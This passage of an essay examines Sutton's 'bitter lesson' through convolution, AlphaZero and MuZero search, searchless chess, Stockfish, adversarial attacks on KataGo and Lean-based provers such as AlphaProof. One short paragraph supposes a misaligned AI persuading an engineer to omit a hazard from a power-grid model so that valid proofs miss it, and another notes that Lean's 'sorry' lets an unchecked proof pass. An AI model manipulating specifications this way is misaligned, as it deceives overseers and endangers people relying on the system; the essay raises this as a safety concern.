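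The change of course fits Sutton's advice fairly well. The programme stopped funding abilities that general models would acquire anyway and instead funded tools that become more useful as those models improve. Ammann also avoids committing to any single language for describing systems, because that would limit later uses. The decision is evidence of what the programme's leaders expect, but not of whether the tools work. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

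Safety proofs still depend on human judgment about the world, even when checking them takes little computation. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would prove its designs safe and have non-AI methods check the proofs. The paper acknowledges that any such proof depends on a world model, which describes how the environment responds to actions. Ammann likewise expects that as proof becomes automatic, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

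Ammann also leaves open how much the approach depends on the AI being aligned. A sound checker rejects a false proof from any source, so an AI that only searches for proofs does not have to be trustworthy. But under the programme, AI would also help people write specifications and world models. If a misaligned AI persuaded an engineer to leave one hazard out of the model of a power grid, every later proof about the grid could be valid without accounting for that hazard.

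## The view that every design mixes computation and human knowledge

Several critics of Sutton's essay argue that every successful AI system combines a great deal of computation with a great deal of human knowledge, so advice to prefer one to the other is little help in designing the next system. They doubt that structure can be sorted into a kind that uses computation and a kind that encodes human knowledge. People who expect scale to overtake safety designs and people who want to build safety from search and checking both assume that it can.

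### What convolution builds in

Sutton's own account of computer vision shows the difficulty, because he accepts convolution in modern vision systems. Convolution applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image, so a network that has learned to spot a cat's ear in one corner of a photograph can spot it anywhere.

Nottingham's *the bitter lesson six years on* describes the two assumptions behind this design, that neighbouring pixels matter most and that the same features matter everywhere. These assumptions greatly reduce how much the network has to learn. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a detector that covers 3 by 3 pixels has nine numbers to adjust, while a layer that separately connected every pixel to every position in an output of the same size would have 100 million. But the assumptions are specific to pictures and would be useless for a table of medical records, where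 the column next to a patient's height might hold a postcode.

Convolution also fits awkwardly with Sutton's advice to stop building in simple ideas about space and symmetries, because it builds in the simple idea that a cat is still a cat after it moves to the left.

### Human work inside general methods

The roboticist Rodney Brooks's first objection in *A Better Lesson*, his March 2019 reply to *The Bitter Lesson*, was that convolution is human knowledge built into a network. He thought that making a network learn this knowledge instead would be pedantic and would require many orders of magnitude more computation. He also objected that designers leave out knowledge people use. People see a stop sign as red in almost any light, but one network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. More training images might fix that, but people would have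 to collect and label them, which Brooks regards as another way of building in human knowledge. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such a system succeeds without human input, because people chose its architecture, training method and labels.

Sutton counts Deep Blue, his first example, as a victory for search, but Michael Nielsen, a physicist who describes himself as an outsider to the field, argues that it was also a hybrid of computation and human knowledge. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, but it scored them using roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge. For instance, if a rook stood behind a pawn and that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the credit it would get on an open file. That detail was critical in the second game of the 1997 match against Kasparov.

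Csaba Szepesvári, who worked with Sutton at DeepMind and the University of Alberta, goes further. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Li, 2022) summarises a 2020 talk in which he called it a fallacy that more data and less structure wins. He argued that structure is always present, even in gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts a network's numbers in small steps that reduce the error, so it works only if such steps can lead to a good network.

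Szepesvári gives his mathematical reasons in the lecture slides *Large scale learning and planning in reinforcement learning* (2021), which put "search helped by structure" at the heart of the field. Without further assumptions, a planner's work grows either exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead or in proportion to the number of possible situations, and Go has about 10^172 board positions. Programs can handle such problems only by compressing them, for example with a formula that estimates the value of positions they have never visited. Choosing a kind of formula that suits the problem means making an assumption about the problem.

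*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) shows theoretically that a simple neural network can discover some kinds of structure from data alone. For instance, a house price might depend on a hundred measurements only through one weighted sum, and the network could find that sum without a hint. But which kinds of structure a network can discover depends on its architecture and training algorithm, both of which people choose.

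### How much structure, and whether it blocks scaling

Defenders of the lesson can accept all of this and reply that what matters is how much people build in, and whether it stops a system from using more computation. Alex Goldie made the first point on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast, when he said that most breakthroughs in the past decade of deep learning came from "reducing structure and leveraging data more". Sutton makes the second point in the essay itself, where he objects to built-in knowledge because it tends to complicate methods. Convolution hardly does that, since a convolutional network can still grow and learn from more images.

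Later results mostly supported the defenders. The Vision Transformer, introduced in 2020, cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. Nottingham reports that it achieved leading results after training on more than 300 million images. Brooks was right that doing without convolution takes a lot of resources, but those resources turned out to be available. People still chose to cut the images into patches, so the design has less built-in knowledge, but still some.

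Other built-in knowledge keeps its advantage as systems grow. A review, *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Some of these networks respected a symmetry of physics, such as the fact that rotating a molecule rotates the forces with it. Those networks stayed ahead of the others at larger scales, and how fast a network improved depended on its architecture.

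A difference in that rate matters much more than a head start. Suppose the error is C^−0.3 with the symmetry and C^−0.2 without it, where C is the amount of computation. To match a symmetric network that used a million units, the other network needs a billion, or a thousand times as much. To match one that used ten billion, it needs a hundred thousand times as much. If both networks have the same budget and it grows every year, the one without the symmetry falls further behind.

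Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, thinks the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. By that criterion, it would apply more to chess maxims, which are rules of thumb with exceptions, than to the rotation of a molecule, which obeys an exact law.

The defenders' reply answers Brooks's convolution example better than it answers his demand to count a system's total cost, including human work. Designers can reuse convolution in many vision systems, but people may have to label new data for a new task. However, one of his cost arguments has held up poorly. He reported that the doubling time for computation on a chip was stretching towards 20 years, but Epoch AI's recent figure for the doubling time of AI chip performance per dollar is 1.7 years.

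Once defenders talk about degrees of structure, they no longer dispute Szepesvári's claim that structure is everywhere. His other claim, that nobody can predict which methods will work and so researchers should pursue a variety of them, is harder to answer. Defenders can usually identify the structure that blocked progress only after someone has succeeded without it. A reader of Brooks's post proposed building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but never right ones, then admitted that it was not at all obvious how to do so.

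Nielsen raises a similar problem about timing. Sutton says that general methods win "ultimately", which could mean in five years or in a hundred. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, when computers were much slower. An engineer who had to beat Kasparov that year needed Deep Blue's 8,000 features, even if they were bound to become obsolete.

### Open-ended problems and unfamiliar cases

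In *The Next Decade in AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) objected that Sutton's examples of games, object classification and speech recognition are closed-ended problems, while common sense is open-ended. He illustrated this with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. When he wrote that he had dropped off his clothes at the dry cleaner's, had not collected them, and wondered where they were, the model answered that they were at his mother's house. He predicted that AI systems would forever resemble GPT-2 unless they reasoned with detailed internal models of the world.

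That prediction was wrong if it meant that people would have to design those internal models. Much larger language models now answer such questions easily, although nobody hand-coded knowledge of dry cleaning into them. Scale succeeded in the kind of domain where Marcus had expected it to fail, which is a stronger reply to him than any argument about degrees of structure.

A smaller example from Marcus has held up better. He describes a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, so the last digit is always 0. Given 0011, it typically returns 0010. A network built to apply one rule to every digit, as convolution applies one detector to every part of an image, would have learned from the other digits to copy a 1 in the last place, even though no example had a 1 there.

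*The Structure Gap* (2026) makes this point more generally. In one experiment, networks learned from 16,384 graphs of eight points to tell whether a path led from one point to another. They were then tested on graphs of 24 points to see how much accuracy they lost. An ordinary path-finding program needs no examples and is correct at either size. The paper concedes that with unlimited data, a network could often come close to the structured method. The paper also assumes that the structure is correct, and a program with a wrong map of the graph would make confident mistakes at any size.

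### Structure that language models write

Much of this dispute assumes that people produce formal knowledge by hand. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, which blamed the failure of formal language systems on the cost of human annotation, argues that this assumption no longer holds. A language model can now propose the logical form of a sentence, a dictionary entry or a new grammar rule. It makes mistakes, but correcting its drafts takes a person less time than writing them from scratch. Eventually the model would propose logical forms and a reasoning program would check them for consistency, with no person involved. Both steps would then improve with computation.

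If so, a grammar encodes human knowledge when linguists write it, but the same grammar could be a product of computation when a model writes it. The same may apply to safety specifications that AI systems write.

The evidence so far is limited. The paper's grammar produced correct logical forms for all 33 sentences tested, after their ambiguities had been resolved. Language models did part of that preparation well, correctly resolving ambiguities such as who has the telescope in "I saw the man with the telescope" 95% of the time. When they produced the whole grammatical structure directly, they linked only 12.4% of words correctly, which is the paper's reason for keeping the grammar. But a person still checks the models' work, and the grammar covers more sentences only when new patterns are added.

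A consistency check also misses errors that cause no contradiction. If a model translates "most birds fly" as "all birds fly", the check misses the error until the system encounters a flightless bird, such as a penguin. Sutton would probably have doubts as well, since he and Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that synthetic data is "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system has to keep correcting its picture of the world.

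Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the decline of formal methods differently. Early computers could hold only very simplified descriptions of the world, and explicit reasoning made up for what those descriptions left out. A traffic light, for example, reduces a busy junction to three colours so that a driver can decide quickly. Self-driving cars that tracked every vehicle and exchanged information might not need the light. On this account, language models are making formal descriptions easy to produce just as machines come to need them less.

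Sun expects that people would continue to need symbols to state what they want and check whether they are getting it, because a pedestrian can't inspect the calculations of a hundred cars and a city can't write laws about the numbers inside a neural network. But reasoning still couldn't recover a distinction that the symbols leave out. For example, knowing only that a light is green isn't enough to work out whether a child has just run into the road.

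But scarce computation seems to be only part of the explanation. Nielsen notes that nobody uses deep learning to build a pocket calculator. A calculator is exact and needs little computation, so faster computers give no reason to replace it with a network. He also observes that human insight into algorithms has done far more for factoring large numbers than Moore's law has.

### Three questions to ask of any structure

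The dispute suggests judging a piece of structure by how it behaves as computation and tasks grow, instead of by whether it contains human knowledge. A designer can ask:

1. Does it improve with more computation while its human-written part stays the same?
2. Must the human-written part grow as the task grows?
3. Would a stronger learner do as well without it?

The first question comes from the defenders' reply, the second from Brooks's concern about hidden human work, and the third from the Vision Transformer, which lacks a design that had once seemed essential.

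A hand-written chess opening book, which lists recommended replies for the first moves of a game, does badly on all three. Like a list of chess maxims, it becomes faster to use on a faster computer but no better. It also has to grow quickly to cover more of the game. If it allows for three plausible moves by the opponent at each turn, it needs 243 lines to last five turns and 59,049 to last ten. A stronger learner can do without it, as AlphaZero did when it taught itself chess from the rules alone. The answers would change if a program compiled the book by searching each position overnight. The pages might look the same, but a longer search could improve them without anyone writing another line.

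Plain look-ahead search follows every legal sequence of moves to a fixed depth and chooses the move that leads to the best position. It improves with computation, but slowly, because the computation required grows exponentially with depth, as described in Szepesvári's slides. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ten turns ahead means examining 30^10 sequences, or about 590 trillion. Deep Blue, running at top speed and taking no shortcuts, would have needed 34 days to examine them. A computer 30 times as fast could search only one turn further in the same time.

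The search procedure doesn't have to grow to search deeper or play a stronger opponent, but the formula that scores the final positions may have to. Deep Blue's formula had grown to 8,000 features. On the third question, a learner that judged every position perfectly wouldn't need to look ahead, because it could pick the move that led to the best position. Any weaker learner can still avoid some mistakes by looking ahead.

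## What scales and what people supplied in AlphaZero's tree search

Deep Blue combined look-ahead with hand-made scoring of positions. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, kept the look-ahead but learned the scoring. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the same algorithm learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting from random moves. AlphaZero generalised AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only Go.

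AlphaZero combines search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends, so it is a good test of how long a search designed by people stays useful once a program can learn.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value for the position. The probabilities are a first guess about which moves are worth considering, and the value estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. A strong human player makes similar judgments at a glance, before calculating anything.

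The program then looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search. During training, it ran 800 simulations for every move it played. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play, choosing moves for both sides, until it reaches a position new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move along the line.

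At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + P × c × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number that have tried any move from the same position. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus. It is large for a move with a high probability but few simulations, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the weight c as 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652), which rises only to 1.29 after 800 simulations.

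Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves. Then √N is 10, c is just over 1.25, and the scores are:

| Move | Average value Q | Probability P | Simulations n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

The next simulation tries C. Its average is the lowest of the three, but the search has tried it only ten times. If the simulation reaches a poor position worth 0.28, C's average drops to 0.48 and its score to 0.69, so the following simulation goes to A. The search therefore spends most of its effort on good moves and still returns to the others now and then. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move it has tried most often. (A move with a high average may owe it to a handful of lucky simulations.)

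### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

During training, AlphaZero plays both sides of every game. Its search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the program uses the search as a teacher. For each position it records π, the share of simulations that went to each move. When the game ends it also records the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

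(z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the difference between the result z and the network's forecast of it, v, which is on the same scale. The second, summed over all moves, penalises move probabilities p that differ from the search's choices. The third discourages very large parameters, and k sets how strongly.

In the position above, the search divided its simulations 60, 30 and 10, while the network's probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%. The second term is then 0.94. It would be 0.90 if the network had matched the search, so training shifts some probability from C to A. If the network had valued the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and training would raise the value. The next search uses the improved network and finds even better moves.

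Sutton complained that Deep Blue could not test its own scoring formula. AlphaZero partly addresses this by testing its scoring against the results of finished games, although only games it has played against itself.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the training games and 64 newer ones to train the network. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. After four hours, it overtook Stockfish, the open-source program that had won the 2016 computer chess championship. In 100 games against Stockfish at a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

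AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero's neural network made up for that difference by directing the search towards promising moves. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match did not compare them with equal computing power.

### What people supplied and what the programs learned

The Stockfish of that time contained a lot of human chess knowledge. People had written features for pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces, along with rules about which moves to examine first and which to skip. It could also use an opening book and a table of solved endgames. AlphaZero used none of this, and it discovered the twelve most popular human openings during self-play.

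People still supplied the complete rules of each game, which AlphaZero used to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score the result. People also chose to represent the board as a stack of grids the size of the board, with extra grids for information such as castling rights. They set a maximum game length and adjusted the random noise that made the program try unusual moves for the typical number of legal moves in each game. Silver and colleagues list these as the only domain knowledge. People also designed the search formula and the training method, which the list reasonably leaves out, since both were the same for every game.

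MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced two years later, had to learn the rules that AlphaZero used when looking ahead. It turns the current board or screen into internal numbers. A learned function then predicts how a move would change those numbers and what reward would follow. The numbers don't have to resemble a board, as long as MuZero can use them to predict the value of a position, the reward and the moves that the search will favor.

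| Part of the system | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Search formula and training method | Supplied | Supplied |
| Encoding of the board | Supplied | Supplied |
| Effect of each move during look-ahead | Supplied | Learned |
| Legal moves | Supplied | Supplied for the current position, learned for look-ahead |
| End of the game during look-ahead | Supplied | Learned |
| Who won a finished game | Supplied | Supplied |
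| Which moves look promising | Learned | Learned |
| How good a position is | Learned | Learned |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network at each step of the search. It also achieved the best average score at the time on 57 Atari video games, without a simulator to plan with.

The human-written part of tree search therefore doesn't have to grow with the task, at least among games. The rules of Go don't get longer when the opponent is stronger. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a system could be both general and strong, whereas earlier champion programs had each been built for one game. But even MuZero needed an outside signal of who had won. Search alone cannot determine this, and outside games, success is rarely so easy to specify.

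### More search or more training

Tree search also gets stronger with computation alone, though how much depends on the accuracy of whatever guides it. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a fully trained MuZero more search time per move. At Go it kept improving up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as the searches in its training, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which had the exact rules. In the Atari games it improved only slightly and levelled off at around 100 simulations, which they suggest was because its learned model of those games was less accurate.

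Training scales too. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that AlphaZero's strength at Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players line up pieces, rose predictably with the computation used for self-play.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied whether enough training would make search unnecessary. He used Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board, and trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so an 11 by 11 board should take 49 times as much as a 9 by 9 one.

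Jones then varied how much the trained models searched when playing. Ten times as much training computation could replace about 15 times as much search with no loss of strength. For example, a program that searched 225 positions per move could search only 15 after ten times the training, and only one, which means no look-ahead, after a hundred times. Jones was surprised that the exchange was so even, since a search has to deal with only one position while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

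Training is done once, while search uses computation on every move, so a developer whose program will play millions of games may prefer to train more. But these programs could play Hex perfectly on a small board, and chess is a harder test.

### Grandmaster chess without look-ahead

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play chess without searching. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move for a twentieth of a second, which gave about 15 billion evaluations. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these evaluations. To play, the program picks the move with the highest predicted evaluation.

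Ruoss and colleagues' model reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish the occasional tactical mistake more severely.

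Larger networks played better. Ratings in the researchers' own tournament rose from 2025 for the network with 9 million parameters to 2259 for 136 million and 2299 for 270 million. The largest network was still well below the 2711 of the Stockfish version it learned from, and the researchers could not tell whether further scaling would close the gap.

The same tournament tests more directly whether search helps a stronger network less. AlphaZero's value network had a rating of 1992 when it chose the move leading to the position it rated highest, and a search of 400 simulations raised that to 2470. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, has a stronger network, which had a rating of 2418 on its own and 2858 with the same amount of search. Search therefore added 478 points for the weaker network and 440 for the stronger one, a small difference given that they started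 426 points apart.

The searchless program also owed its skill to search, because every evaluation it learned from came from Stockfish's look-ahead. It also needed Stockfish's help to finish games, because when several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%.

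### Stockfish's recovery

After AlphaZero, the hand-built chess program Stockfish lost the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship to Leela Chess Zero in May 2019 and again in April 2020. Later in 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced its hand-written scoring function with a small neural network, designed so that the program can update the network's result after a move instead of recalculating it from scratch.

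AlphaZero kept tree search but, unlike Stockfish, didn't use alpha-beta search, which abandons a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already available. People have added many shortcuts to alpha-beta search over the decades. One of them, already present in the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat, tests what would happen if a player passed instead of moving. If the player would still be doing very well, the line is probably good enough to need no further study. Chess doesn't allow passing, and the shortcut can go wrong in the rare positions where passing would be the best option.

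Stockfish used its new network to beat Leela in October 2020 and has won every main event of the championship since. As of November 2026, it is the strongest chess program for ordinary processors, with an estimated rating of 3650. Its developers report that version 19, released in September 2026 with the network redesigned again, gained up to 44 points over version 18.

This result fits poorly with the expectation that general methods will replace everything people have made by hand. Learning did replace the hand-made scoring, as Sutton would have predicted, but a search full of human shortcuts has stayed at the top for six years. Some of the old scoring may also survive. Ruoss and colleagues note that Stockfish 16's network learned from the evaluations of an earlier version, which used human rules of thumb. But the shortcuts work only for chess and similar games, and someone has to keep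 tuning them. AlphaZero's search transferred to shogi and Go without that work.

### Tree search over language

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek tried the same search on a language model's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), their report on a reasoning model, lists this among its unsuccessful attempts. They had the model tag the steps of its reasoning so that the search would have something like moves to choose between.

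DeepSeek's researchers ran into two problems. The first was the number of possible sequences. A chess player has about 30 legal moves, but a language model may choose its next word or part of a word from 100,000, so ten steps of text allow 10^50 sequences, far more than ten turns of chess allow. The second was the difficulty of training a value model to guide each step, because it had to judge half-finished reasoning. AlphaZero improved by repeatedly learning from its own search, but DeepSeek could not get that cycle to work. Search could still improve answers when the researchers paired it with a value model trained beforehand.

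DeepSeek added that these failures did not prove the method could not work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the project's history and shows that DeepSeek's researchers instead made progress with reinforcement learning, using simple rules to reward correct answers and the right format.

Eight months later, *DeepSearch* (2025) reported success using tree search while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematical tests, the best result at the time for a model of its size, and the method needed 5.7 times fewer hours of computing than simply training for longer. Fixed rules can check the answers to such problems, as they can check the proofs that AlphaProof searches for. This gives the search a reliable target and makes the task easier than the general reasoning DeepSeek had in mind. The model was also small,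 and a larger one might gain less.

### How attackers beat a superhuman Go program

All of these results concern playing strength. Using search to make a system safe would also require it to prevent disasters, including those an opponent is trying to cause.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which learns by self-play and searches much as AlphaZero does. They trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These attackers could run KataGo's network on positions and use its output, but had no access to its internals. During games, they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

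The first attacker won by tricking KataGo, playing without search, into ending the game with a pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

So they trained another attacker against the patched program, this time with about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This attacker found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger just one move before the capture.

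The attacker loses to human amateurs. But a Go expert on the research team learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the trick was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it started winning again with a slightly different version of the same trick.

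Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was the developer's method, run for much longer. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for new ways to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to resist them. The third was a new Go program built around a transformer instead of a convolutional network, in case convolution had made KataGo concentrate on small areas of the board and miss the ring.

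| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the defences | None | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo before the defences | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo before the defences | 1 million | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo before the defences | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo trained on example positions, 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
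| KataGo trained on example positions, 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo trained on example positions, 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The attackers differ between programs, so the figures are best for comparing different amounts of search within the same program. Before the defences, increasing search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 simulations to 10 million, cut the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two of those four figures also come from only 50 games each.

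Search helped more when combined with training. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. This attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. But the attacker from the final round still won 42% at 65,536 simulations.

The nine rounds resemble the contest that McAleer proposes for training graders. Such a contest can take a lot of computation, and in these rounds finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had met, but an attacker could still beat it with a slightly different ring of stones. People who know the attack see little difference between its versions and find them all about equally easy to stop.

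### Why look-ahead inherits the network's mistakes

A search scores a move by averaging the network's values for the positions it reaches. Silver and colleagues argue that the errors in those values tend to cancel out, and that this gives averaging an advantage over alpha-beta search, which can carry one badly wrong value all the way back to the choice of move. (Stockfish's later success with a neural network suggests that alpha-beta search can cope with this in practice.)

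Averaging cancels errors only if they are unrelated. If each value is off by a random amount of about 0.2, averaging 400 of them leaves an error of about 0.01, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of values. But if the network overrates every position with a ring of stones by 0.3, the average of 400 such positions is still 0.3 too high, and a larger search of the same positions would not reduce that error.

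The search can correct this error if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, such as the one just before the capture. This can be slow, because the selection formula uses the same network's output to choose which moves to explore. Suppose the network gives the opponent's winning reply a probability of 0.1%, and the reply seems 0.3 worse than the opponent's best alternative. The search would then run more than 20,000 simulations through that position before AlphaZero's formula selected the reply once. The capture may also depend on several such moves in a row.

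Self-play can leave these errors uncorrected. Training compares the network's values with the results of real games, but in self-play both sides make the same errors. If both misjudge a vulnerable ring as safe, neither attacks it, and the games contain no evidence that the network is wrong. After the transformer failed as well, Tseng and colleagues concluded that self-play was a likely cause. They suggested, but did not test, training against a varied population of opponents or using methods that aim directly for play that no opponent can exploit.

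When one of AlphaZero's simulations reaches the end of a game, the score follows exactly from the rules, so the search doesn't need the network to evaluate that position. Stockfish's table of solved endgames provides exact results for positions before the end of the game. A program built the table by working backwards from finished games through every position with up to six pieces, and some with seven. The table gives a perfect move in each of these positions, so no attacker can exploit it. A full Go board has far too many positions for such a table, so KataGo depends on its network for most of the game.

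## Whether proof assistants stay useful as AI gets stronger

Fixed rules can determine whether a finished proof is correct, just as they determine who has won a finished game of Go. A proof assistant is software that applies those rules to proofs written as code. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

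As AI gets stronger and makes fewer mistakes, it may need proof assistants less, but people may need them more because the AI's proofs become too long for a person to read.

### How Lean checks a proof

The following complete Lean proof shows that if two statements P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. For example, if it is cold and raining, it is raining and cold.

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
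  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces P and Q as any two propositions, and gives the statement to prove. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". Everything after `by` is the proof. The second line assumes that P and Q are both true and names this assumption `h`. The third splits the goal, "Q and P", into two smaller goals. The fourth uses the second half of `h` to prove Q, and the last uses the first half to prove P. If someone wrote `h.1` in the fourth line, Lean would report an error, because `h.1` proves P and the goal there is Q.

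Commands such as `intro` and `constructor` are tactics, small programs that build the underlying proof, called a proof term. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof term as a data structure containing the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. Here the proof term is a one-line function that takes a proof of "P and Q" and returns the two halves in the opposite order.

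Lean's kernel, the part that people have to trust, checks the proof term that a tactic builds. So a faulty tactic may waste time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted if the kernel is correct. The kernel also checks a proof the same way whether a professor or an AI wrote it.

Lean has a placeholder called `sorry` for gaps that the user means to fill later. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that `sorry` closes any goal, so anyone who receives a Lean proof from an AI has to check that the proof doesn't contain it.

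### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treated proving a theorem as a game in which the position was the list of unproved goals and each move was a tactic. A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggested tactics and estimated how hard the remaining goals were. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero used the suggestions and estimates to decide which lines of proof to explore.

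AlphaProof lost one point for every tactic, which favoured short proofs. Where a tactic split a goal in two, Hubert and colleagues counted only the longer branch. The proof above therefore scores −3, for `intro`, `constructor` and one `exact`, although it uses four tactics. Splitting a problem into two branches of six steps scores better than splitting it into branches of ten and two, so the rule rewarded AlphaProof for dividing problems into pieces of similar difficulty.

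The network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps of human-written proofs in Mathlib. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the researchers trained a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into around 80 million Lean statements. A translation that changed a problem's meaning did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the new statement, and Lean would still check the attempt correctly. Reinforcement learning, the main phase of training, took the equivalent of about 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

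For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on the problem at hand. A language model wrote many variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practised on those. If the problem was about every whole number, for instance, a simpler variant might ask only about even ones. Hubert and colleagues measured how the share of solved problems rose with the computation spent on each:

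| Computation per problem | Past olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The olympiad column leaves out geometry, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates. Computation per problem grows 360,000-fold from the first row to the last, yet the share of olympiad problems solved doesn't quite double. With the most computation, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the number theory problems but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

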